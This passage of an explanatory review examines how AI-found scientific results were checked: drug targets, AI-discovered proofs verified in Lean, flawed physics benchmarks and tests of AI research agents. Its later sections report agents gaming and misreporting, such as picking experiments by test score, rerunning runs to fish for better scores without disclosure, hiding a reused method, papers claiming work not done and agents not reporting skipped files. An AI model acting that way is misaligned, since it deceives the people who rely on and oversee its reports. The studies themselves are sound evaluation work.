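The program, DiffDock, predicts how a small molecule fits into a protein by repeatedly refining a guess about the molecule's position. In 100 seconds, it predicted that enterololin binds to LolCDE, according to *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD* (Dillon, 2025). LolCDE is a group of proteins that *E. coli* needs to survive. It starts the transport of lipoproteins (proteins with fatty chains attached) from the bacterium's inner membrane to its outer one.

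MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* describes three kinds of laboratory test. In the first, the researchers bred resistant *E. coli* and read their DNA. The mutations were in the genes for LolCDE, specifically *lolC* or *lolE* according to *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* (Gartrell, Trigler and colleagues, 2026). If enterololin acted on some other protein, the mutations should have been in that protein's gene. *E. coli* has more than 4,000 genes, so the mutations are unlikely to have fallen in these by chance. But a mutation in LolCDE could conceivably protect the bacterium by compensating for damage elsewhere in the same pathway.

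The group also measured which genes the bacteria switched on or off when exposed to the drug. The pattern indicated a problem with lipoprotein transport. Signs of DNA damage, for example, would have counted against LolCDE as the target. The test is better at identifying the affected pathway than the exact protein. Gartrell and colleagues report that lolamicin, another drug that acts on LolCDE, affects bacteria in much the same way as globomycin, which blocks an earlier step in making lipoproteins.

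In the third test, the researchers used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make bacteria produce less LolCDE. A shortage of the drug's target should have effects similar to the drug's, so if the shortage had disrupted something else, LolCDE would probably have been the wrong target. The results again pointed to lipoprotein transport, though here too, a drug that blocked a neighbouring step might have given a similar result.

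A binding experiment could separate these possibilities. Gartrell and colleagues describe one for fendiline, a heart drug that also kills some bacteria. Chemists added a light-activated group that bonds to nearby proteins, then extracted the drug from the cells with any attached proteins. They found LolF, the counterpart of LolC and LolE in another species. For enterololin, the same review describes the docking prediction and the mutants but no binding measurement. There is therefore strong evidence that enterololin disrupts LolCDE, but much weaker evidence that it binds at the exact position DiffDock predicted, inside LolE.

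The proposed cause also implies which species the drug should kill. Dillon describes enterololin as attacking only the family Enterobacteriaceae. Gartrell and colleagues note that, when combined with a compound that opens the outer membrane, it is also moderately active against *Serratia marcescens*, which belongs to a different family but has LolCDE. *Acinetobacter baumannii*, which has LolF instead, survives high doses of the same combination. These results roughly fit the idea that the drug's range depends on the transporter rather than the family, although biologists cannot yet explain all the differences in strength.

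### How much credit DiffDock deserves

Stokes estimates that a thorough study of a drug's mechanism can take two years and cost $2 million, while this one took six months and cost $60,000 because the group had a definite target to test. He told Dillon that researchers cannot yet assume such predictions are right, and his group still did its usual experiments.

It is less clear how surprising the prediction was. In 2023 the same group had reported using machine learning to find abaucin, an antibiotic that disrupts lipoprotein transport in *A. baumannii*. According to Gartrell and colleagues, the group then looked for more drugs that act on this pathway, and used docking to test the idea that enterololin was one. The two universities instead describe LolCDE as a lead from DiffDock. If the researchers already suspected this pathway, DiffDock had far fewer than 300 proteins to choose from. The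 case would then be weaker evidence that DiffDock can find unknown targets, though the laboratory evidence about the drug would be just as good.

One correct target also isn't enough to estimate DiffDock's success rate. Researchers could estimate it by running DiffDock on several dozen antibiotics that have known targets and were not in its training data, then counting how many it gets wrong.

### A sealed answer about gene transfer

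Google's AI co-scientist is a system of language-model agents that propose and rank hypotheses. In 2025, researchers at Imperial College London gave it a question they had already answered in unpublished work.

The question was about phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and pieces of bacterial DNA that hijack phages to spread. José Penadés, one of the researchers, calls these pieces "a parasite of a parasite" in Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*. The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* explains that some of these pieces carry instructions for a phage's head but not its tail. A phage needs a tail to get its DNA into a cell, and a given tail fits only certain bacteria. Yet the same tailless pieces are found in many bacterial species.

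The London group had found that the heads pick up tails from different phages, which lets them enter different bacteria. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that the question took years to resolve by experiment. The co-scientist offered five hypotheses, and the one it ranked first matched the group's answer.

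The prediction was blind in that the system could not have read the unpublished paper, but the test was much weaker than CASP. The people who chose and worded the question knew the answer, and they judged whether the hypothesis matched it. The test also had only one question. If an expert could have listed ten plausible mechanisms, ranking them at random would have put the right one first one time in ten, and in the top five half the time.

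The main objection is that most of the answer had already been published. The researchers had given the system their own 2023 paper, which reported that these elements steal tails from phages. At the time, they thought the tails had to come from a phage infecting the same cell. The system still had to work out that the heads could also use tails from elsewhere. Penadés has acknowledged that all the pieces were published, and credits the system with putting them together.

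This makes the hypothesis less original but not worthless, since the group had the same pieces and took years to combine them. The system may simply have overlooked the assumption that had held the researchers back. That would help only when the assumption is wrong, and a single question cannot show how often the system would discard a correct one. Giving the same material to other models, and to biologists who did not know the answer, would show how strongly it hinted at the answer.

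The group's experiments support the broad mechanism, but the group did not design them to test the details of the machine's version. One of the other four hypotheses may be a better test, because nobody knew the answer when the system proposed it. The researchers had not thought of that hypothesis and began to investigate it.

### Rentosertib: is TNIK the cause?

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) gradually fills the lungs with scar tissue. Patients typically live for two to four years after diagnosis, and the approved drugs only slow the decline. Insilico Medicine developed the drug rentosertib to treat IPF by targeting a possible cause found with machine learning.

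Insilico's program PandaOmics ranked possible targets using data on patients' tissue, networks of interacting genes and the scientific literature. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that TNIK came first. TNIK is a kinase, an enzyme that changes the activity of other proteins by attaching phosphate to them. The researchers had limited the list to kinases and receptor kinases and filtered it for novelty and for how easily a drug could reach the target, so TNIK was first only among the targets that met these criteria.

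To check the program, they trained it on data from before a certain date and tested whether it predicted the targets that drug companies took up later. This measures how well it predicts what companies will pursue, not how well it finds causes of disease. Ren and colleagues note that earlier targets for IPF had failed to produce effective treatments.

A second program designed molecules to block TNIK. In binding tests, the one that became rentosertib occupied half of the TNIK at a concentration of about 4 nanomolar. But the drug also inhibits other kinases involved in scarring, though less strongly. One of them, TGFBR1, is part of the receptor for TGF-β, a signal that drives much of the scarring in IPF. Rentosertib could therefore reduce scarring even if TNIK were the wrong target.

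Ren and colleagues tested TNIK's role without the drug by using a genetic method to reduce TNIK in a line of lung cancer cells. The cells responded less to TGF-β, and their gene activity changed in a similar way to that of cells given rentosertib. This should not have happened if TNIK had nothing to do with the process. *TRAF2 regulates the progression of pulmonary fibrosis through β-catenin-Snail signaling pathway* reports that a different TNIK inhibitor, KY05009, reduced scarring in mice whose lungs had been damaged by radiation. This makes it less likely that rentosertib's other targets explain all of its effects, unless the two drugs share those targets.

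For a stricter test, researchers could use the same logic as with the resistant bacteria and breed mice whose TNIK is slightly altered so that it still works normally but rentosertib cannot bind it. If the drug reduced scarring in these mice as much as in others, binding TNIK could not be the main reason it works.

### Rentosertib in patients

Even if TNIK drives scarring in cells and mice, blocking it may not help patients. In a phase 2a trial, doctors at 22 sites in China gave 71 patients rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. They measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. *AI Meets IPF*, the developers' own account, gives these results for the highest single dose and the placebo:

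| Group | Patients | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98.4 ml | +10.9 to +185.9 ml |
| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 ml | −116.1 to +75.6 ml |

The difference is about 119 ml. Combining the two margins of error gives

√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 ml,

so the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −11 to +249 ml and includes zero. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and the 60 mg group was one of three that received the drug, which gave chance more opportunities to produce a good result. One patient on the placebo and one on a lower dose also had two measurements before treatment that differed by more than 600 ml, and a few unreliable readings can matter a great deal in groups this small.

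Insilico also measured proteins in the patients' blood. The level of one protein linked to collagen, the main material of scars, fell with treatment, and it fell more in patients whose breathing improved. This is evidence that the drug affects scarring, but a drug that worked through TGFBR1 could produce the same change.

A company can start a trial on promising but uncertain evidence, so *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* gives rentosertib's progress from the laboratory to patients too much weight when it treats that progress as validation of the approach behind the drug. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico went straight to phase 3 in China, skipping the larger phase 2b trial that often comes first.

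In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in the phase 3 trial. The trial is a fully held-out experiment, because the company fixed the target and the molecule years before anyone could know the result. Under the published design, 320 patients will receive the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors will know which (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

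*Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports on a trial of another IPF drug, in which patients on placebo lost 258 ml in a year and those on the higher dose lost 126 ml. If Insilico divides its patients equally between drug and placebo, and their results vary about as much as those of the US patients, the margin of error on the difference will be about 60 ml. A benefit of 119 ml would be clearly detectable. Insilico's trial should also show whether any benefit lasts, which 12 weeks was too short to show.

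If the phase III trial succeeds, it will show that rentosertib works, but not that it works by blocking TNIK. TNIK could also have a role in the disease even if the trial fails, since the dose might be too low or the treatment too late. Proffitt (2026) reports in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* that the company will measure patients' proteins again to learn how the drug acts. These measurements would be better evidence if Insilico stated beforehand which proteins should change if the drug works through TNIK, and which should change if it works through TGFBR1.

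Insilico expects the first results in December 2029, ten years after it chose TNIK. By July 2026 it had nominated 31 drug candidates for development, and rentosertib was the first to reach phase 3. Rentosertib's success would be weak evidence about how often Insilico's programs choose the right target until the other candidates have also succeeded or failed.

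## Answers that can be checked once found: mathematics and cryptography

Insilico will have to wait years to learn whether its drug works. In mathematics and cryptography, people can sometimes check an answer within minutes, even one that took decades to find. Anyone can check such a *self-certifying answer* using only the answer itself, so its source does not matter.

If a check almost never passes a wrong answer, a mathematician can let a program make a million attempts and keep whatever passes, without the usual danger in picking the best of many candidates. AI systems produced several answers of this kind in 2026, though some took much more checking than others.

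### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn several numbers into several others. If a map's Jacobian determinant, a quantity from calculus, is nonzero at a point, the map can be undone near that point. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map whose determinant is never zero can be undone everywhere, so two different inputs can never give the same output.

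In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable. He did so in a very casual post on X, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. The map turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and the rest of the arithmetic is just as easy. The determinant takes a little longer to compute by hand, but algebra software immediately shows that it is −2 everywhere. This disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed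 the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle in an entry dated the day of the announcement.

The check did not explain why the map works. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao describes it as looking like "a massive miracle", because about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to cancel. Mathematicians later found that the map is a disguised form of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A cubic with three different linear factors can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, which is why three inputs give the same output.

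### The seeds of the elliptic curves

A US cryptography standard adopted in 2000 lists several elliptic curves whose coefficients come from 160-bit numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had chosen seeds that produced secretly weak curves. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that the NSA's Jerry Solinas had generated the seeds from a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

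In October 2026 Anthropic's researchers announced that Claude had found the real source of the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started with the time on a computer's clock. The same starting time always gives the same sequence, so anyone can repeat the process. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, repeated it with his own program and published the results in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). When started with 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, the generator gives the published seed for the curve P-256 as its 1,842nd candidate. Six starting times account for ten published seeds.

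A coincidence is practically impossible. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so trying 10,000 candidates for each second would cover about 6 × 10¹¹ of the 2¹⁶⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) possible seeds. The chance of hitting a particular seed by luck is therefore less than one in 10³⁶.

Valsorda also considers whether the NSA could have planted a weakness. The generator produced about as many valid seeds that the NSA did not publish as ones that it did, and he could not find out why the others were left out. He therefore assumes that the NSA could have chosen any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, which gives about 2³⁰ choices. A technique that cryptographers had suggested for planting a weakness needed 2⁷⁰, about a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that 2³⁰ is too few for any deliberate backdoor. His argument is convincing, but it concerns what the NSA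 could have done, so nobody can confirm it by running the generator again.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A carefully scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs.

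Mathematicians had to check the proof that the unit distance conjecture is false, because nobody can confirm the result by counting pairs of points. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With an ε that small, the number of points, n, would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the extra factor, n^ε, reached 2.

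OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to read the argument because he knew the relevant number theory, and he was soon convinced. Nine mathematicians signed the resulting paper, but their signatures don't represent nine independent checks. One of them, Timothy Gowers, writes that he lacks the background for a detailed assessment. Another, Victor Wang, says checking went fairly smoothly because the simplified argument fits on a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one.

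Human readers can also be fooled. Melanie Matchett Wood, also one of the nine, points out that a published success does not show the times an AI system claimed a proof and was wrong. She expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince mathematicians that it has a proof than to find a correct one. A week of expert reading is therefore a less reliable check than a short calculation.

### A proof that a computer checked first

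Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made their conjecture in the late 2000s while studying quantum computers. It is about polynomials in bits (variables that are 0 or 1) whose values stay between 0 and 1. The *influence* of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) uses this example:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

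Flipping x₄ always changes *f* by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes *f* by 0.2 if x₂ is 1 and has no effect otherwise, so its influence is (0.04 + 0) / 2 = 0.02. The conjecture is that if a polynomial has variance *v* and degree *d*, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, however many bits there are.

After a quantum computer has looked at its input *T* times, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial of this kind with degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can estimate this chance by repeatedly reading the most influential bit until the others hardly matter. If the conjecture is true, this doesn't take many steps, so a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary computer.

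The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran a research system on a non-public Anthropic model and had a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day. The proof checker Lean accepted the proof, and experts then read it and wrote a shorter exposition. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he does not yet understand the proof, but believes it because Lean certified it and other experts understand it. He had blogged in 2019 about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong, so he had reason to be careful.

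Mathematicians increasingly have to rely on such certificates because they cannot keep up with new proofs. Later that month, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) was still trying to take in AI-assisted proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, when he learned of another, which shows that the number of steps needed to multiply two *n* by *n* matrices grows as *n* to the power 9/4.

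### What Lean guarantees

In Lean, a person or an AI system writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it is. The kernel could contain a bug, but checking the result with a second program, such as Isabelle, makes the risk of error small.

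The proof may still rest on unproved assumptions. Authors can fill a gap with the word "sorry" or add an axiom of their own, and Lean can list any such assumptions a theorem depends on. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the unit distance proof that contains no "sorry" but assumes two earlier theorems without proving them. The researchers compared both theorems with the original sources by hand. A separate version of about 33,000 lines assumes the same two theorems. Lean has therefore certified that the disproof follows from these theorems, which number theorists have long accepted.

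A physical formula derived from axioms can be wrong because the axioms are wrong. Mathematicians mostly agree on their axioms, so the greater danger is that the formal theorem doesn't mean what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. A careless use of subtraction can make the formal version of a hard problem trivial, and Lean will still accept the proof.

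Two correct theorems can also sound alike. Erdős originally conjectured a bound of n^(1 + C/log log n) on unit distances, where *C* is a constant. Alpöge found a one-page disproof, which also has a Lean proof. The disproof is weaker than OpenAI's result, because the number of unit distances can exceed Erdős's bound for every *C* without reaching n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε. Someone told only that Lean had confirmed that "the unit distance conjecture is false" would not know which result had been proved.

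### Problem 124, and problems already solved

Erdős left hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved problem 124 and proved its answer in Lean. Nguyễn (2025) asked on a Lean forum, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first needed to confirm that the statement was correct.

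Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them. Without that condition, the answer follows from a known result called Brown's criterion, and Aristotle solved this easier version. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that Harmonic's Boris Alexeev believed the formal statement matched the one on the website. He may well have been right, because the condition was missing from Erdős's own wording.

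Mistakes like this matter more when a program tries a long list of problems. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 open problems have a flaw that makes them easy. A program that solves all 10, along with 3% of the other 990, will produce about 40 valid proofs, and a quarter of them will answer an unintended question. Lean almost eliminates false proofs, but flawed problems will still be overrepresented among those the program solves.

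One way to count the failures that announcements leave out is to choose the problems beforehand. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom selected 68 of 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%.

Lean also cannot check whether a result is new, so researchers have to search the literature, as they do with crystals. Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom's site changed 111 problems from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but that some had been solved years earlier and only rediscovered. A correct proof of one of these would be useful to the site's readers but would not be a discovery.

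A certificate also does not establish who deserves credit. Wood notes that OpenAI's unit distance paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work. If a human author had done this, mathematicians would assume the author did not know of the work, but a language model has in some sense read all of it.

People also have to judge what a theorem is worth and what it implies. Bloom asks whether mathematicians learned something about geometry from the unit distance result, and gives a qualified yes because it revealed a new use for number theory but no new geometric tools. After the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his followers that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead." Aaronson objected that the theorem rules out only a kind of speedup that most experts had not expected to exist, and does not affect the quantum algorithm for factoring numbers.

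### When the answer key is wrong

Theoretical physicists often calculate numbers that are harder to check than the Jacobian map. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 such calculations from experts, who had worked out the answers but not published them. Most were variations on known results, and each would typically take an expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could use the web and run code, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3.

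Astra's score was lower at first. When the researchers and experts rechecked several answers they had marked wrong, they found that Astra's answers were correct and the human solutions contained subtle errors. The one remaining failure was on a problem that asked for an equation to produce a given curve. Its solution involved some play on the wording.

Other physics tests had the same trouble on a larger scale. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 308 apparent errors by AI models on six of them:

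| Source of the apparent error | Cases |
|---|---|
| Flawed question or reference answer | 194 |
| Grading program rejected a correct answer | 95 |
| Model was wrong | 19 |

One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same number. In another test, a question about magnetic spins did not say which of two conventions to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. On a test of condensed matter physics, correcting the questions and answers raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 61% to 87%.

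### Grading a system that is better than its graders

Suppose an answer key is wrong on 10% of problems, a model is wrong on 2%, and their errors are unrelated. Only the key is wrong on 0.1 × 0.98 = 9.8% of problems, and only the model is wrong on 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8%. When they disagree, the key is wrong about 84% of the time. That figure falls to 14% if the model is wrong on 40% of problems, so a disagreement is stronger evidence of an error in the key when the model is more accurate.

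With an uncorrected answer key, the good model would score about 88%, while a model that repeated every human mistake would score 100%. Training a model on this key would reward it for copying the mistakes.

Correcting the answer key can itself bias the score. Chandra and colleagues describe rechecking answers that disagreed with the key, but not those that matched it. Such corrections can only raise the score. If the expert and the model made the same mistake, the model's wrong answer would count as correct. These answers are too specific to match by luck, but the expert and the model could have used the same faulty formula from the literature. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

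Ansari and colleagues likewise checked only rejected answers on four of their six tests. On the other two, they checked every question they covered, whether or not the model's answer had been rejected, and the model's corrected score still rose to about 87% on both. Checking only rejected answers therefore does not fully explain the large improvement.

Graders can reduce the bias by rechecking a random sample of matching answers and by asking a second expert to solve disputed problems without seeing the model's answer. They should also look at the reasoning, because a matching numerical answer does not establish that an analytical argument in physics is valid, as *PHYRD* (2026) points out.

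All of this assumes that experts can recognise a mistake once someone points it out. They could in TheoPhysEval, where the calculations took about a day. For a calculation that would take them a year, they might not be able to tell whether the model or the answer key was wrong. Lean's kernel avoids this problem because it checks proofs mechanically. Physicists could use it to check the algebra in a calculation, but they would still have to judge whether the equations describe the right physical system.

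## What checks of AI research agents have found

AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, and an experimenter can compare the prediction with the real structure. An AI research agent, usually a language model that can use a computer, may pick the question, design and run the experiments, decide which results to report and argue for them in a paper. Each of these steps can go wrong separately, and someone who reads only the paper may not notice. Most tests of agents so far have been in machine learning and other computational fields, where an agent can do a whole study without a laboratory.

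### Choosing what to study

Reviewers tend to like the ideas of language models until somebody tries them out. Si and colleagues (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas, some from experts and some from a language model, which they assigned at random. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after execution. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how much the average scores changed:

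| Score | AI ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the ideas were tested, reviewers rated the AI ideas higher on effectiveness than the experts' ideas, 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards the AI ideas scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, but that gap is small enough to be chance. The study therefore shows that reviewers overrated the AI ideas when they had to guess whether an idea would work, but not that the experts' ideas were better. The model that proposed the ideas is now at least 18 months old, and newer ones may propose better ideas.

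### Choosing data and results

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that turn a task description into a finished paper. They invented a puzzle for the test, so neither system could have found the answers on the internet. In the puzzle, a program must learn whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule.

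Luo and colleagues first offered the systems 20 datasets of varying difficulty and asked them to choose four. The dataset names didn't indicate difficulty, but the systems could see the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for easier datasets. The AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its choices from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18% when the scores were hidden. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of its selections, which is a poor way to choose but doesn't make the results look better.

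Researchers tested for leakage by secretly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would indicate a problem. With 10,000 test cases, chance moves the score by only about half a percentage point. The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. In those runs it had replaced the data with an easier set of its own or used only part of the data, rather than looking at the test labels. Its papers did not always mention these changes.

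In another test, Luo and colleagues examined how the systems choose which results to report. They took sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on the training data and the test data, then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. A careful researcher selects without looking at the test scores, so the choice should not change. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the experiment that did worst in training before the reversal, but picked it 49% of the time afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems were therefore choosing partly by test score, which inflates the score they report.

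Both systems used language models from 2025 or earlier. The agents of 2026 are much more capable, but they still sometimes pick results this way.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Human researchers had recently solved this problem with a method called SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, which cost thousands of dollars.

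On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also slowed training. With equal training time, the part of its method that followed the rules achieved 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models reported more than that. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a score varies by about one point from run to run, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above average, even though the method has not improved. Both models noted this in their own records, where Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described their mechanisms at length, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on.

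Before Epoch AI had finished writing up the experiment, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, which contained the human answer. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not name the method in its write-up, though it had searched the code for "SDPO" while working. Its score is therefore little evidence of whether it can invent anything. Even with the answer probably in their training data, the newer models did not match the original result, which suggests that carrying out an idea was also difficult for them.

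Both models' reported improvements were exaggerated, which is evidence that someone has to check an agent's reported improvement before using it. The result is weaker evidence about AI research in general because it comes from a single task and two models.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

An unpublished paper can also provide a hidden answer to a more open question, as in the test of Google's co-scientist on gene transfer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model is suited to. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend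 on the model, and further money for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents could do the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments almost without help. Their opening hypotheses also resembled the authors'. But they tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave them up too soon. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, the agent tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap".

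The two agents could request reviews from another copy of the model, which never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. It found many of the same faults as the human reviewers but listed them alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues found no serious cheating, whereas Epoch AI did. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues checked dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. In five cases, a subordinate agent misreported a result, and the agent in charge caught it each time. The difference between the two findings may be due to the task. Epoch AI's models were trying to raise a score, and rerunning an experiment raises a score. Rerunning helps much less when the goal is a paper that persuades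 an expert.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approaches to the same questions, so they may have been harsh. Some of the project's leaders were also already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They published the reviews, and logs for one of the two questions, so others can judge for themselves. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways when it worked on one of the questions with different software. But two questions are too few to show how often agents would succeed, and both required a new idea, which much everyday research does not.

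### Papers that do not match the work

A larger study used 15 questions and nine agents. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, what follow-up studies they would like to see done on their own papers. One suggested study would find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. The scientists wrote down the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet, and the agents received these with the task. Each agent wrote 15 papers. GPT-6 Astra then judged each of the 135 papers four times, with access to the code and logs.

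None of the papers met every condition, and 114 failed the conditions for honesty. In 90 papers, the text did not match the code. In 85, the numbers contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work the agent had not done. Only two papers presented invented numbers, typed into the code, as computed results.

No paper passed, partly because the marking was strict and required each paper to pass every item. Nearly all (128) lacked at least one required file or record. The judge found that a smaller majority (83) missed the scientific targets themselves.

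Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, looked more closely at what had gone wrong. They checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of these, 45 turned out not to be results, 158 came from the right experiment, and 53 had no proper support. But 47 of the 53 did appear in the agent's files, as something else:

| What the paper reported | What the number was |
|---|---|
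| Accuracy ("fidelity") of 0.9992 for the new method | The result of the old method |
| An average error of 0.045 | A standard deviation from another experiment |
| Extra computing steps by a factor of 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |
| A result of 0.1000 | A setting in a configuration file |

An automated check that only searches the agent's files for each number would have accepted about nine in ten of the unsupported ones, because the files contain so many numbers that 88% of deliberately wrong values also matched something. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around the number with the labels in the file. It approved 85 numbers, of which 78 were right. Most of the numbers it did not approve were right too, so a failure to find the source is a reason for a person to look, not evidence of dishonesty.

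Agents also overstate how much they have done on simpler tasks. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents containing planted defects. In two thirds of the runs, the agent did not open some of the files, and in about four fifths of those runs it did not tell the user that it had skipped them. The runs with misleading reports missed planted defects almost twice as often as the runs that covered every file. A user could not have learned about the skipped files from these reports, but could have found them by checking a list of the files that the agent opened.

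### Reading the logs

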